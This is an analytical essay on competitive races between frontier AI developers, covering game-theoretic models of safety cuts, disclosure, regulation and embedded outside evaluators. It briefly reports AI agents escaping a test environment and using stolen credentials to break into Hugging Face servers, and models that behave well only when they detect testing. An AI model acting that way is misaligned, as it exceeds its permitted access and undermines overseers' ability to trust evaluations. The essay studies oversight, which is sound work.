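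Cheats survive if punishing them harms the punisher too much, and a weaker institutional penalty is less effective. The teams also learn what their partners did in the previous round, while developers that test in private don't learn this about each other. A public promise with no penalty attached is not a pledge in this sense, because a developer can break it and keep its lead.

Han and colleagues point out that a vaccine maker cannot collect its prize until the authorities have seen evidence that the product is safe, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually release its system without such evidence. Mandatory approval before release would remove much of the gain from skipping tests. The developer would pay for the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rule but would need enough expertise to recognise a bad test. If the law required approval only for public sale, developers could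 still deploy unapproved systems internally.

### Sharing the winnings

A developer that will earn something even if it loses the race has less reason to rush. This is one attraction of the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors proposed in a 2020 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. As Han and colleagues describe it, companies or governments promise in advance to share a large part of any enormous AI profits with society. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, instead treats the clause as an equal split between the leader and the follower.

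The effect of sharing the prize depends greatly on who receives the money. In the race model, having the winner give half its prize to the public might be fair, but it would do little to slow the race, because careful and careless winners would lose the same share. At a risk of 0.6, rushing past a careful rival would still earn 31 points, compared with 26 for matching the rival's caution.

If the winner gives half its prize to the loser, rushing past a careful rival again yields 31, but matching that rival still yields 51, because two careful teams already split the prize equally. A careful team that loses to a rusher gets 30.6 instead of 0.6, and the trust threshold falls to about 1 percent. Sharing does not make teams careful when they have no joint interest in caution. At a risk of 0.2, for example, both would still prefer to play Unsafe. Sharing also weakens the incentive to do good work,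 since a company can collect half the prize without winning.

Under either version, the winner has to pay when it has the most money to resist. Han and colleagues note that the clause needs substantial legal machinery, and Kapelko thinks it needs an enforcer that can compel payment. In March 2026, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* still listed the clause as a proposal.

OpenAI's 2018 charter goes further than sharing profits. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, the company promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

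OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. This could make the end of a race less dangerous, because OpenAI would give up its own chance of winning and the leader would no longer have to fear being overtaken by it. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was close enough and careful enough to qualify, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise might also encourage speed, since a rival has to get close to AGI before it can receive any help.

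On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published new principles by its head, Sam Altman. They do not mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker than a commitment to step aside because it sets no trigger and does not promise that OpenAI will stop competing. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he did not explain what had happened to the principle of stepping aside.

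OpenAI did not replace the charter's text, and the clause was still on its website on June 24, 2026. There is no public sign that the company has ever invoked it. On November 30, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards but also argued that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

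### A fee for working together

Kapelko proposes a broker that would help developers share resources, charge them a fee and spend the money on safety research. The proposal builds on Tan's 2025 model of two companies, in which the first to release gets most of the value but a disaster hurts both.

Suppose the first company to release pays 10 and gets 80 percent of the technology's value, while the second pays nothing and gets 20 percent. The release has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it goes wrong, the technology yields nothing and each company suffers damage of 100. When the technology is worth 30, the first company expects to lose 10.8 and the second to lose 15.2. Both would prefer no release, but if one happens, each would rather be first.

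In this example, the companies start to rush once the technology is worth about 21, but releasing it only makes sense for the first company above about 47. Tan calls the range between these values the "Suicide Region". It exists because both companies would suffer the same damage, so the damage doesn't affect whether they prefer to go first or second. The range would disappear if the second company's share rose from 20 to 40 percent, which is another argument for sharing profits with a rival. It would also disappear if safety research raised the chance of a safe release to about 97 percent.

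Kapelko's broker would pursue the second solution by pairing up developers that could benefit from each other's computing power, data or discoveries. Direct deals are difficult because, without giving away secrets, rivals have to find out what each can offer, agree on who owns the results and check that both comply. If the broker made this easier, developers could still gain from a deal after paying its fee.

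Without the fee, the deals would increase total expected harm, because they would make the technology valuable sooner and bring the release forward, leaving less time for safety research. Suppose a release has an 80 percent chance of being safe after two years of research but only a 70 percent chance after 18 months, and a disaster does damage of 100. A deal that brings the release forward by six months raises the expected damage from 20 to 30. The fee should then be 10, following the principle of a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they cause others. Safety research would have to go about a third faster to cancel the added danger.

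This finding applies to developers that pool resources and build faster as a result. It does not count against cooperation as Askell and colleagues define it, which is keeping safety work at an acceptable level. An agreement can involve both kinds of cooperation, so a partnership announced as a safety measure may still leave less time for safety work.

The broker would have no legal power to collect the fee. Developers could use the broker to find a partner and then make later deals directly. The broker's only sanction would be to exclude them from future introductions, which works if they expect enough profitable deals to come. Kapelko thinks it would help that there are few leading developers, because they would keep meeting and could notice violations.

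A more serious difficulty is that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. If too much of the fund's work has this effect, the broker speeds up the race more than it improves safety, and arranging more deals cannot fix that. In the more exact version of the model, even a small spillover into capabilities makes additional deals harmful beyond some point. Kapelko suggests paying only for projects that have little measured overlap with capabilities, but concedes that researchers have no agreed way to separate safety from capabilities in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems.

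Setting the fee would also require an estimate of the damage from a catastrophe, and there is no accepted way to measure that. The broker would have to start early, because the fund needs time to grow before the technology becomes valuable enough to rush for. If safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed to close the dangerous range by only about 30 percent, even without leakage.

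### Courts, insurers and government buyers

Liability lets victims sue a developer for harm it has caused, and courts can make it pay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's argument that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. This rewards testing, because a developer with good records of its tests has a better defence. Amodei adds that liability is not enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees. Victims may be unable to prove what caused the harm, and a company cannot pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

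Insurance could make developers pay now for the risk of a lawsuit years away. If insurers charged less for thorough testing, developers would have an immediate reason to test. Nuclear insurers already tie premiums to safety ratings. AI insurers, however, would have to price disasters that have never happened, and they would probably cap payouts. Developers could also go without insurance unless the law or their customers required it.

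Governments can reward caution by buying only from developers that meet a safety standard, with taxpayers bearing any extra cost. But governments can also use their buying power to punish restraint. In February 2026, as Desmarais recounts, Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military access to its AI. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal staff to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on February 28, and some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude. The dispute was about military use of AI, not how long to test it, but it shows that a government buyer and private customers can give a developer opposing incentives.

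### The race to the top

Amodei believes that recruits and customers can reward caution without any new law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and benefits from it, giving its rivals a reason to copy it. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen similar effects with customers and the media.

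If Amodei is right, caution attracts talent and revenue even when rivals rush, so a company loses less by being the only careful one. Careless companies lose staff and sales without anyone having to enforce anything. But this works only for practices that outsiders can see. A recruit can compare published policies more easily than the number of days each company spent on its tests. The evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's recruiting, and Mowshowitz worries that applicants may praise a practice just to fit in.

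Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that a company that leads also speeds up the whole field. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested in June that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two firms. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, also traced a race towards ever more powerful models to the split between them. These are journalists' judgements, and neither measures how much later the same models would have arrived without Anthropic.

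Amodei thinks the record supports his strategy and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company does so only sometimes. His main objection is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even the best current practices are far from adequate. By the same arithmetic as the broker's fee, if a careful leader cuts the time before a dangerous release from two years to 18 months, the practices it spreads have to speed up safety work by a third just to keep the risk the same.

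Anthropic might have this influence even without being in the lead. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to pursue a race to the top from second place or a tie for first.

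## What disclosure between rivals does to a race

Some news gives a rival a reason to hurry, even though there seem to be two reasons for telling rivals as much as possible. A race to the top depends on outsiders being able to see which companies are careful, and a stag hunt depends on what each company believes about the other.

Developers can reveal four kinds of information about themselves:

- how capable their models are, which shows rivals how far ahead or behind they are
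- how much safety work they do, which shows rivals whether anyone else is being careful
- what they plan to build and when (a roadmap), which shows rivals how long they have to respond
- what has gone wrong, such as an accident or a dangerous ability that turned up in testing, which helps others prevent harm but may also show how far the developer has got

They can also publish the technology itself. Of the four kinds of disclosure, this one worried Bostrom most in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so leads shrink. Suppose developers can finish the controls on a very advanced system only after the rest of it works, and need another six months to do so. A company with a year's lead can finish the controls and still be ahead, but one with a month's lead has to skip them or fall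 behind. Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" if it gives away little else. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument against revealing capabilities. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity and ranges from 0 (the team doesn't mind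 who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, teams tend to differ a lot in capability, so cutting safety, which adds at most 1 to a team's score, rarely changes who wins. Each team chooses its safety level once. With two teams, the equilibrium depends on what they know, as follows.

If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(2e), or at full safety if that is above 1.

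If each team knows only its own capability, only a strong team expects to win without taking risks. The equilibrium safety level is x/(1 + e), again capped at 1.

If both capabilities are public, the size of the lead, Δ, determines the result. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The highest safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is therefore Δ/e.

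Suppose µ is 2, e is 1, and Alder is the stronger of two companies. With no information, both would choose full safety. The table shows the chance of disaster in the other two cases.

| Alder's capability | Birch's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 20% | 60% |
| 1.6 | 0.3 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 70% | 50% |

In the first row, Alder knows it is strong and assumes Birch is probably weaker, so it keeps its safety at 0.8. Once it learns that Birch is only 0.4 behind, it has to cut its safety to 0.4, because Birch could profitably overtake it at any higher level. In the second row, the same disclosure shows Alder that it can be completely safe.

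With these settings, disclosure makes the race safer whenever Birch has less than half of Alder's capability, as it does in half of all possible pairs. But disclosure raises the average risk from 33 to 42 percent, because safety cannot go above 1, however large the lead. The next table gives the average risk for other values, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Spread of capabilities (µ) | No information | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
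|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When µ is large and capabilities are private, a disaster can happen only if the winner is weak, which means that both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a disaster can happen whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong. Lower enmity favours public knowledge. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, the level of safety that a leader can maintain with a given lead doubles, while the level that a team chooses when capabilities are private rises by only a third.

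Adding teams also changes the risk more when capabilities are public. If µ is 10 and e is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent when capabilities are private, because the winner is less likely to be weak. When capabilities are public, the risk rises from 10 to 22 percent, because another team is more likely to be close behind the leader.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should share more when enmity and µ are low, and keep their capabilities secret otherwise. They concede in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. The safest case they consider, in which teams don't even know their own capabilities, seemed realistic in 2013, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build powerful AI. It is much less realistic for companies that measure every new model against their rivals' products.

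### When a small lead does not decide the race

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A competitor whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, this model approaches the older one.

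When luck plays a larger part, cutting safety gains competitors less, so they cut less. The effect is strongest when capabilities are public, because the danger then comes from closely matched rivals competing over a small gap. In an example with µ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. Below that, it is safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as the route to the technology becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it spent far more money to speed up the work. If AI follows this pattern, revealing capabilities could help early in the race and be dangerous near the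 end. Ordinary competition for customers is probably not very decisive, but a lead in using AI to build AI could be.

The researchers illustrate their model with four historical races between states. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have held back if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims. Sputnik, also launched in 1957, publicly demonstrated Soviet capability to a close rival, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Most states known to be far behind in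 nuclear weapons accepted a treaty against acquiring them.

There is only one race for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private knowledge, so these cases illustrate the theory but do not test it. Alliances and money could explain much of the difference. Still, the missile race shows how a boast that nobody can check may alarm a rival without discouraging it.

### Hidden progress makes pacing harder

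Fudenberg and Koh reach a more favourable view of transparency when they extend their model of two firms that can race or pace. In the extended model, each firm deploys an improvement only after a fixed lag. Until then, the improvement brings no profit, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. If racing has a speed of 1 and safety progress has a speed of g, the racing firm gains a lead of (1 − g) for each year before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but both firms have the same top speed, so it never catches up. A longer lag before discovery therefore makes cheating more profitable.

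The figures from the earlier example (α = 0.20, β = 0.10, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15) give these limits when the hazard is constant above the safety threshold:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.052 | 5 months |
| 0.055 | 1 year |
| 0.06 | 2.1 years |
| 0.08 | 8.2 years |
| 0.10 or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

Hiding a model for six months would make little difference at a hazard of 0.08, but at 0.052 it would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. The limits also depend on how quickly the industry moves. If all the yearly rates except g were ten times as high, each limit would be a tenth as long, so a one-year limit would become about five weeks.

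The extension probably understates the problem, because it assumes that a hidden model does nothing until the firm deploys it. Real developers use unreleased models to speed up their research, so a hidden lead could grow faster than the extension implies, and an unreleased model can cause harm inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that disclosure can make developers more likely to follow their own safety practices and lets outsiders find lapses, though it accepts that developers may have legitimate concerns about disclosure.

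Faster news of a rival's decision to stop can also prolong a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent and a rival might never stop, Fudenberg and Koh find that quick detection tempts a firm to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. With the same very dangerous technology as before, and an 8 percent chance in each firm's eyes that the other is willing to stop, the outcome depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive on average. If it takes more than about 2.3 years, the firms can still agree to stop on a common date, because waiting for proof is too dangerous. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting is too tempting and the firms race until disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, a firm can risk stopping first, since a willing rival will probably notice in time. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy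 an agreement that a larger improvement would support.

### Why the models disagree

The conclusions differ mainly because the companies have different options once they learn about a rival. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once, so a team that learns of a close rival can respond only by cutting safety. Firms that are pacing themselves can change speed at any time, so each can hold back for as long as the other does. The threat to start racing deters cheating only if the cheating is discovered.

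When capability is the sum of past choices rather than fixed, a company can also learn from its rival's capability whether the rival has kept to the agreed pace, not just where it stands. The firms in the pacing model start level, which is the most dangerous position in a public race for a single prize. It does little harm in this model because both firms go on earning profits and neither has to win.

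Revealing capabilities should help most when companies have agreed on a pace and still have time to react if one of them breaks the agreement. When a company publishes a benchmark score to win customers and no agreement is in place, its rivals learn how close they are but gain no reason to hold back.

Information about safety work can have opposite effects too. In a stag hunt, evidence that Alder is testing fully makes Birch more willing to do the same, but in a race for a single prize, it may show Birch that it can win by being less safe. If e is 1, Alder is 0.4 ahead in capability and it announces a safety level of 0.7, Birch can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. This gives Birch an expected payoff of almost 0.3 instead of nothing. Sharing the methods of safety work is less likely to have this effect, since it makes caution easier for everyone.

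### Warnings that also advertise progress

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model can warn the people who need to defend against it. But rivals may take the warning as a sign that the developer is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that can publish proof of a danger and a competitor that can respond by bringing forward its next investment, such as a training run. In the model, advanced developers keep quiet more often because they have the most to lose if the competitor speeds up.

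In a numerical example, advanced developers publish 18 percent of their dangerous findings and less advanced ones publish 28 percent. The competitor speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. Publishing still slightly reduces the risk of an accident, because the defenders' work outweighs the effect of the faster race. With a larger reward for publishing, the shares rise to 33 and 50 percent, but the competitor speeds up after every warning and the overall risk goes up.

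A confidential channel to defenders works better in this example, even though it protects less well than a public warning. Advanced developers can use it when they fear that a competitor would speed up to catch them, and the competitor then speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings. This makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. Ding also finds that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk if the developer publishes only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, but not necessarily if publicity or subsidies also encourage it to publish.

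On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders repair the software. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for trusted cybersecurity users, but it had been running since February. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published benchmark results, so rivals did not have to infer its progress from the warning alone.

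Clearer evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that news of progress can quickly redirect a developer's work, though not that it leads to less testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that announcements of new capabilities often lead competitors to cut planned evaluations short. Outsiders would find that hard to confirm without seeing the original plans.

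### Roadmaps as promises and as deadlines

In October 2025, Altman disclosed two of OpenAI's internal goals, which were to have an automated AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said that OpenAI might fail completely, but that being open about the goals was in the public interest because of their possible impact.

The second date might reassure a rival that had expected full automation in 2027, but it would give one that had expected it in 2032 a reason to speed up. A dated goal from a leading company could also spread the belief that small leads matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat confident forecasts of rapid progress as a sign that competitors hold that belief.

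OpenAI's dates are targets for finishing systems, so they are a poor basis for mutual restraint. If a developer promised not to build a system before a certain date, or before the system had passed certain tests, rivals would know how much time they could spend on safety without falling behind. They would also need a way to check that the developer kept its promise. There is no agreed test for an automated research intern, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI met its September goal. Even a missed target would not show that the company had been careful.

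Forecasts from company leaders can have a similar effect, even though they commit no one to anything. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that if current trends continued for only another year or two, the likely result would be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He was arguing for regulation, but a competitor could read this as a sign that such powerful AI was close. It is hard to know how rivals reacted to either statement, because they don't publish the plans they had before.

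### What the law brings into the open

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must regularly send the office a summary of the risks from internal use of their models. These incident reports and summaries are not public, and companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

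New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to do this. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The public may get only a summary, and only where publishing one helps to manage the risks.

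These laws require developers to disclose a good deal about their safety procedures and something about released models, but not their roadmaps, the capabilities of unreleased models or the number of days they spent on testing. California's reports come out when the model does, so rivals learn about the model only after the lag that makes secret racing worthwhile. The state's confidential summaries don't solve this, because competitors never see them, but confidentiality does let a developer report a danger without revealing its progress to rivals.

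Companies also tend to publish the kind of news that is more likely to spur a rival. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which appeared just before SB 53 took effect, found that companies shared less about risks than about capabilities. They scored only 32 percent on disclosure of risks, and none described its safeguards in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Even complete disclosure might not show how careful a company is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

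Anthropic supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but in his June essay Amodei wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency". He explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the most serious ones, while disclosure would provide the evidence for better laws later. He now thought that Mythos Preview had shown the risks were real and that policy was at least a year behind the technology.

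Amodei wants the government to treat frontier models more like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

His argument is about public safety, but requiring a company to pass a test before deployment can also help in a prisoner's dilemma, where disclosure alone cannot. The essay does not specify whether "deployment" includes a company's internal use of its own model.

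## Outside evaluators and mutual testing as checks on a rival's claims

A company can announce that it tested a model for eight weeks whether or not it did. If Birch would make the announcement in either case, Alder learns nothing from it. In the stag hunt, Alder has to be two-thirds sure that Birch is careful before full testing is the better choice. If Alder thinks the chance is only 50 percent, it keeps rushing however often Birch repeats its promise.

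Suppose an outside evaluator examines Birch and publishes the result. A careful company gets a clean report 90 percent of the time and a careless one 30 percent of the time. After a clean report, Alder should be 75 percent sure that Birch is careful, and full testing becomes Alder's better choice. But if careless companies get a clean report 60 percent of the time, a clean report raises Alder's confidence only to 60 percent, and Alder still rushes. With these numbers, the evaluator has to catch more than 55 percent of careless companies before a clean report changes what Alder does.

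### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator's ability to catch careless companies depends first on what it can see. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and too narrow, because much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs. Some models also detect when they are being tested.

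Apollo, itself an evaluator, points to an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

An evaluator gains little from access if it cannot interpret what it sees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being evaluated. They must also be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. According to 春夏冬's Japanese-language account, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic's other two conditions are enough access to assess the risks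 properly and freedom to publish.

Evaluators have often not been free to publish whatever they found. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved what its outside assessors published. Its contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors regardless of their results, and some declined the money. A rival reading a favourable report under those terms could not rule out that OpenAI had blocked an unfavourable one.

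### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. Amodei had promised embedded evaluators in an essay the month before. 春夏冬 reports that the team's six members have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They can see how Anthropic trains its models and whether its safeguards work. Anthropic has encouraged employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend.

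Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information from evaluators, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It says that evaluators also work with other companies and could leak the architecture by accident, and that this information seldom matters for judging risk. If it does matter, Anthropic can approve sharing it. The six METR evaluators work under an enforceable contract, and METR's other staff have no part in their work.

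The fear of leaks has some basis. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and safeguards without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories defined beforehand, such as confidential intellectual property, and makes the final decision about what falls into them. METR can say whether it thought a removal was justified and how much access it had. If Anthropic had important evidence removed, outsiders would have to rely on METR to tell them that something was missing.

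Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower rights. In the most limited arrangements, Anthropic decides what to show them, and they can publish only what it approves. They can still learn a good deal. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received 110 pages of extra material for a review it published in July, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months.

### OpenAI's pledge and its agreements

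On September 12, 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also embed evaluators with employee-level access (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI had already asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had published a detailed report in late August.

On October 1, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. He said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said on X (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Mikita Balesni, who was also dismissed, had worked on the investigation too. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She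 said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details. In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

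The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. But evaluators learn a lot from talking with staff, and employees may say less if they believe these conversations could get them fired. That would weaken outside evaluation as a check, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

OpenAI continued to work with METR. On November 16, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce for a first phase of embedded assessments, which focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with METR's terms at Anthropic.

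| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's proposal | Four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safeguards in general | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with a few exclusions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, plus conversations with researchers |
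| Redaction | Only in predefined categories, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including key evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | METR publishes without needing approval | Apollo publishes two reports, but needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof to use what employees say |

Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how refusals and redactions limit its conclusions. OpenAI's contracts gave assessors much less freedom a year earlier.

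METR's task at OpenAI is narrower than at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may make the models safer, but a rival would learn little from it about whether OpenAI is keeping its promises.

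OpenAI gives the assessors access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. Altman had pledged employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge, and he hopes this first phase will lead to something stronger.

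### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of what a rival can learn from an evaluator with deep access. It ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on tests, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

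METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main calculation, based on an index that combines many benchmark scores, gave a speed-up factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

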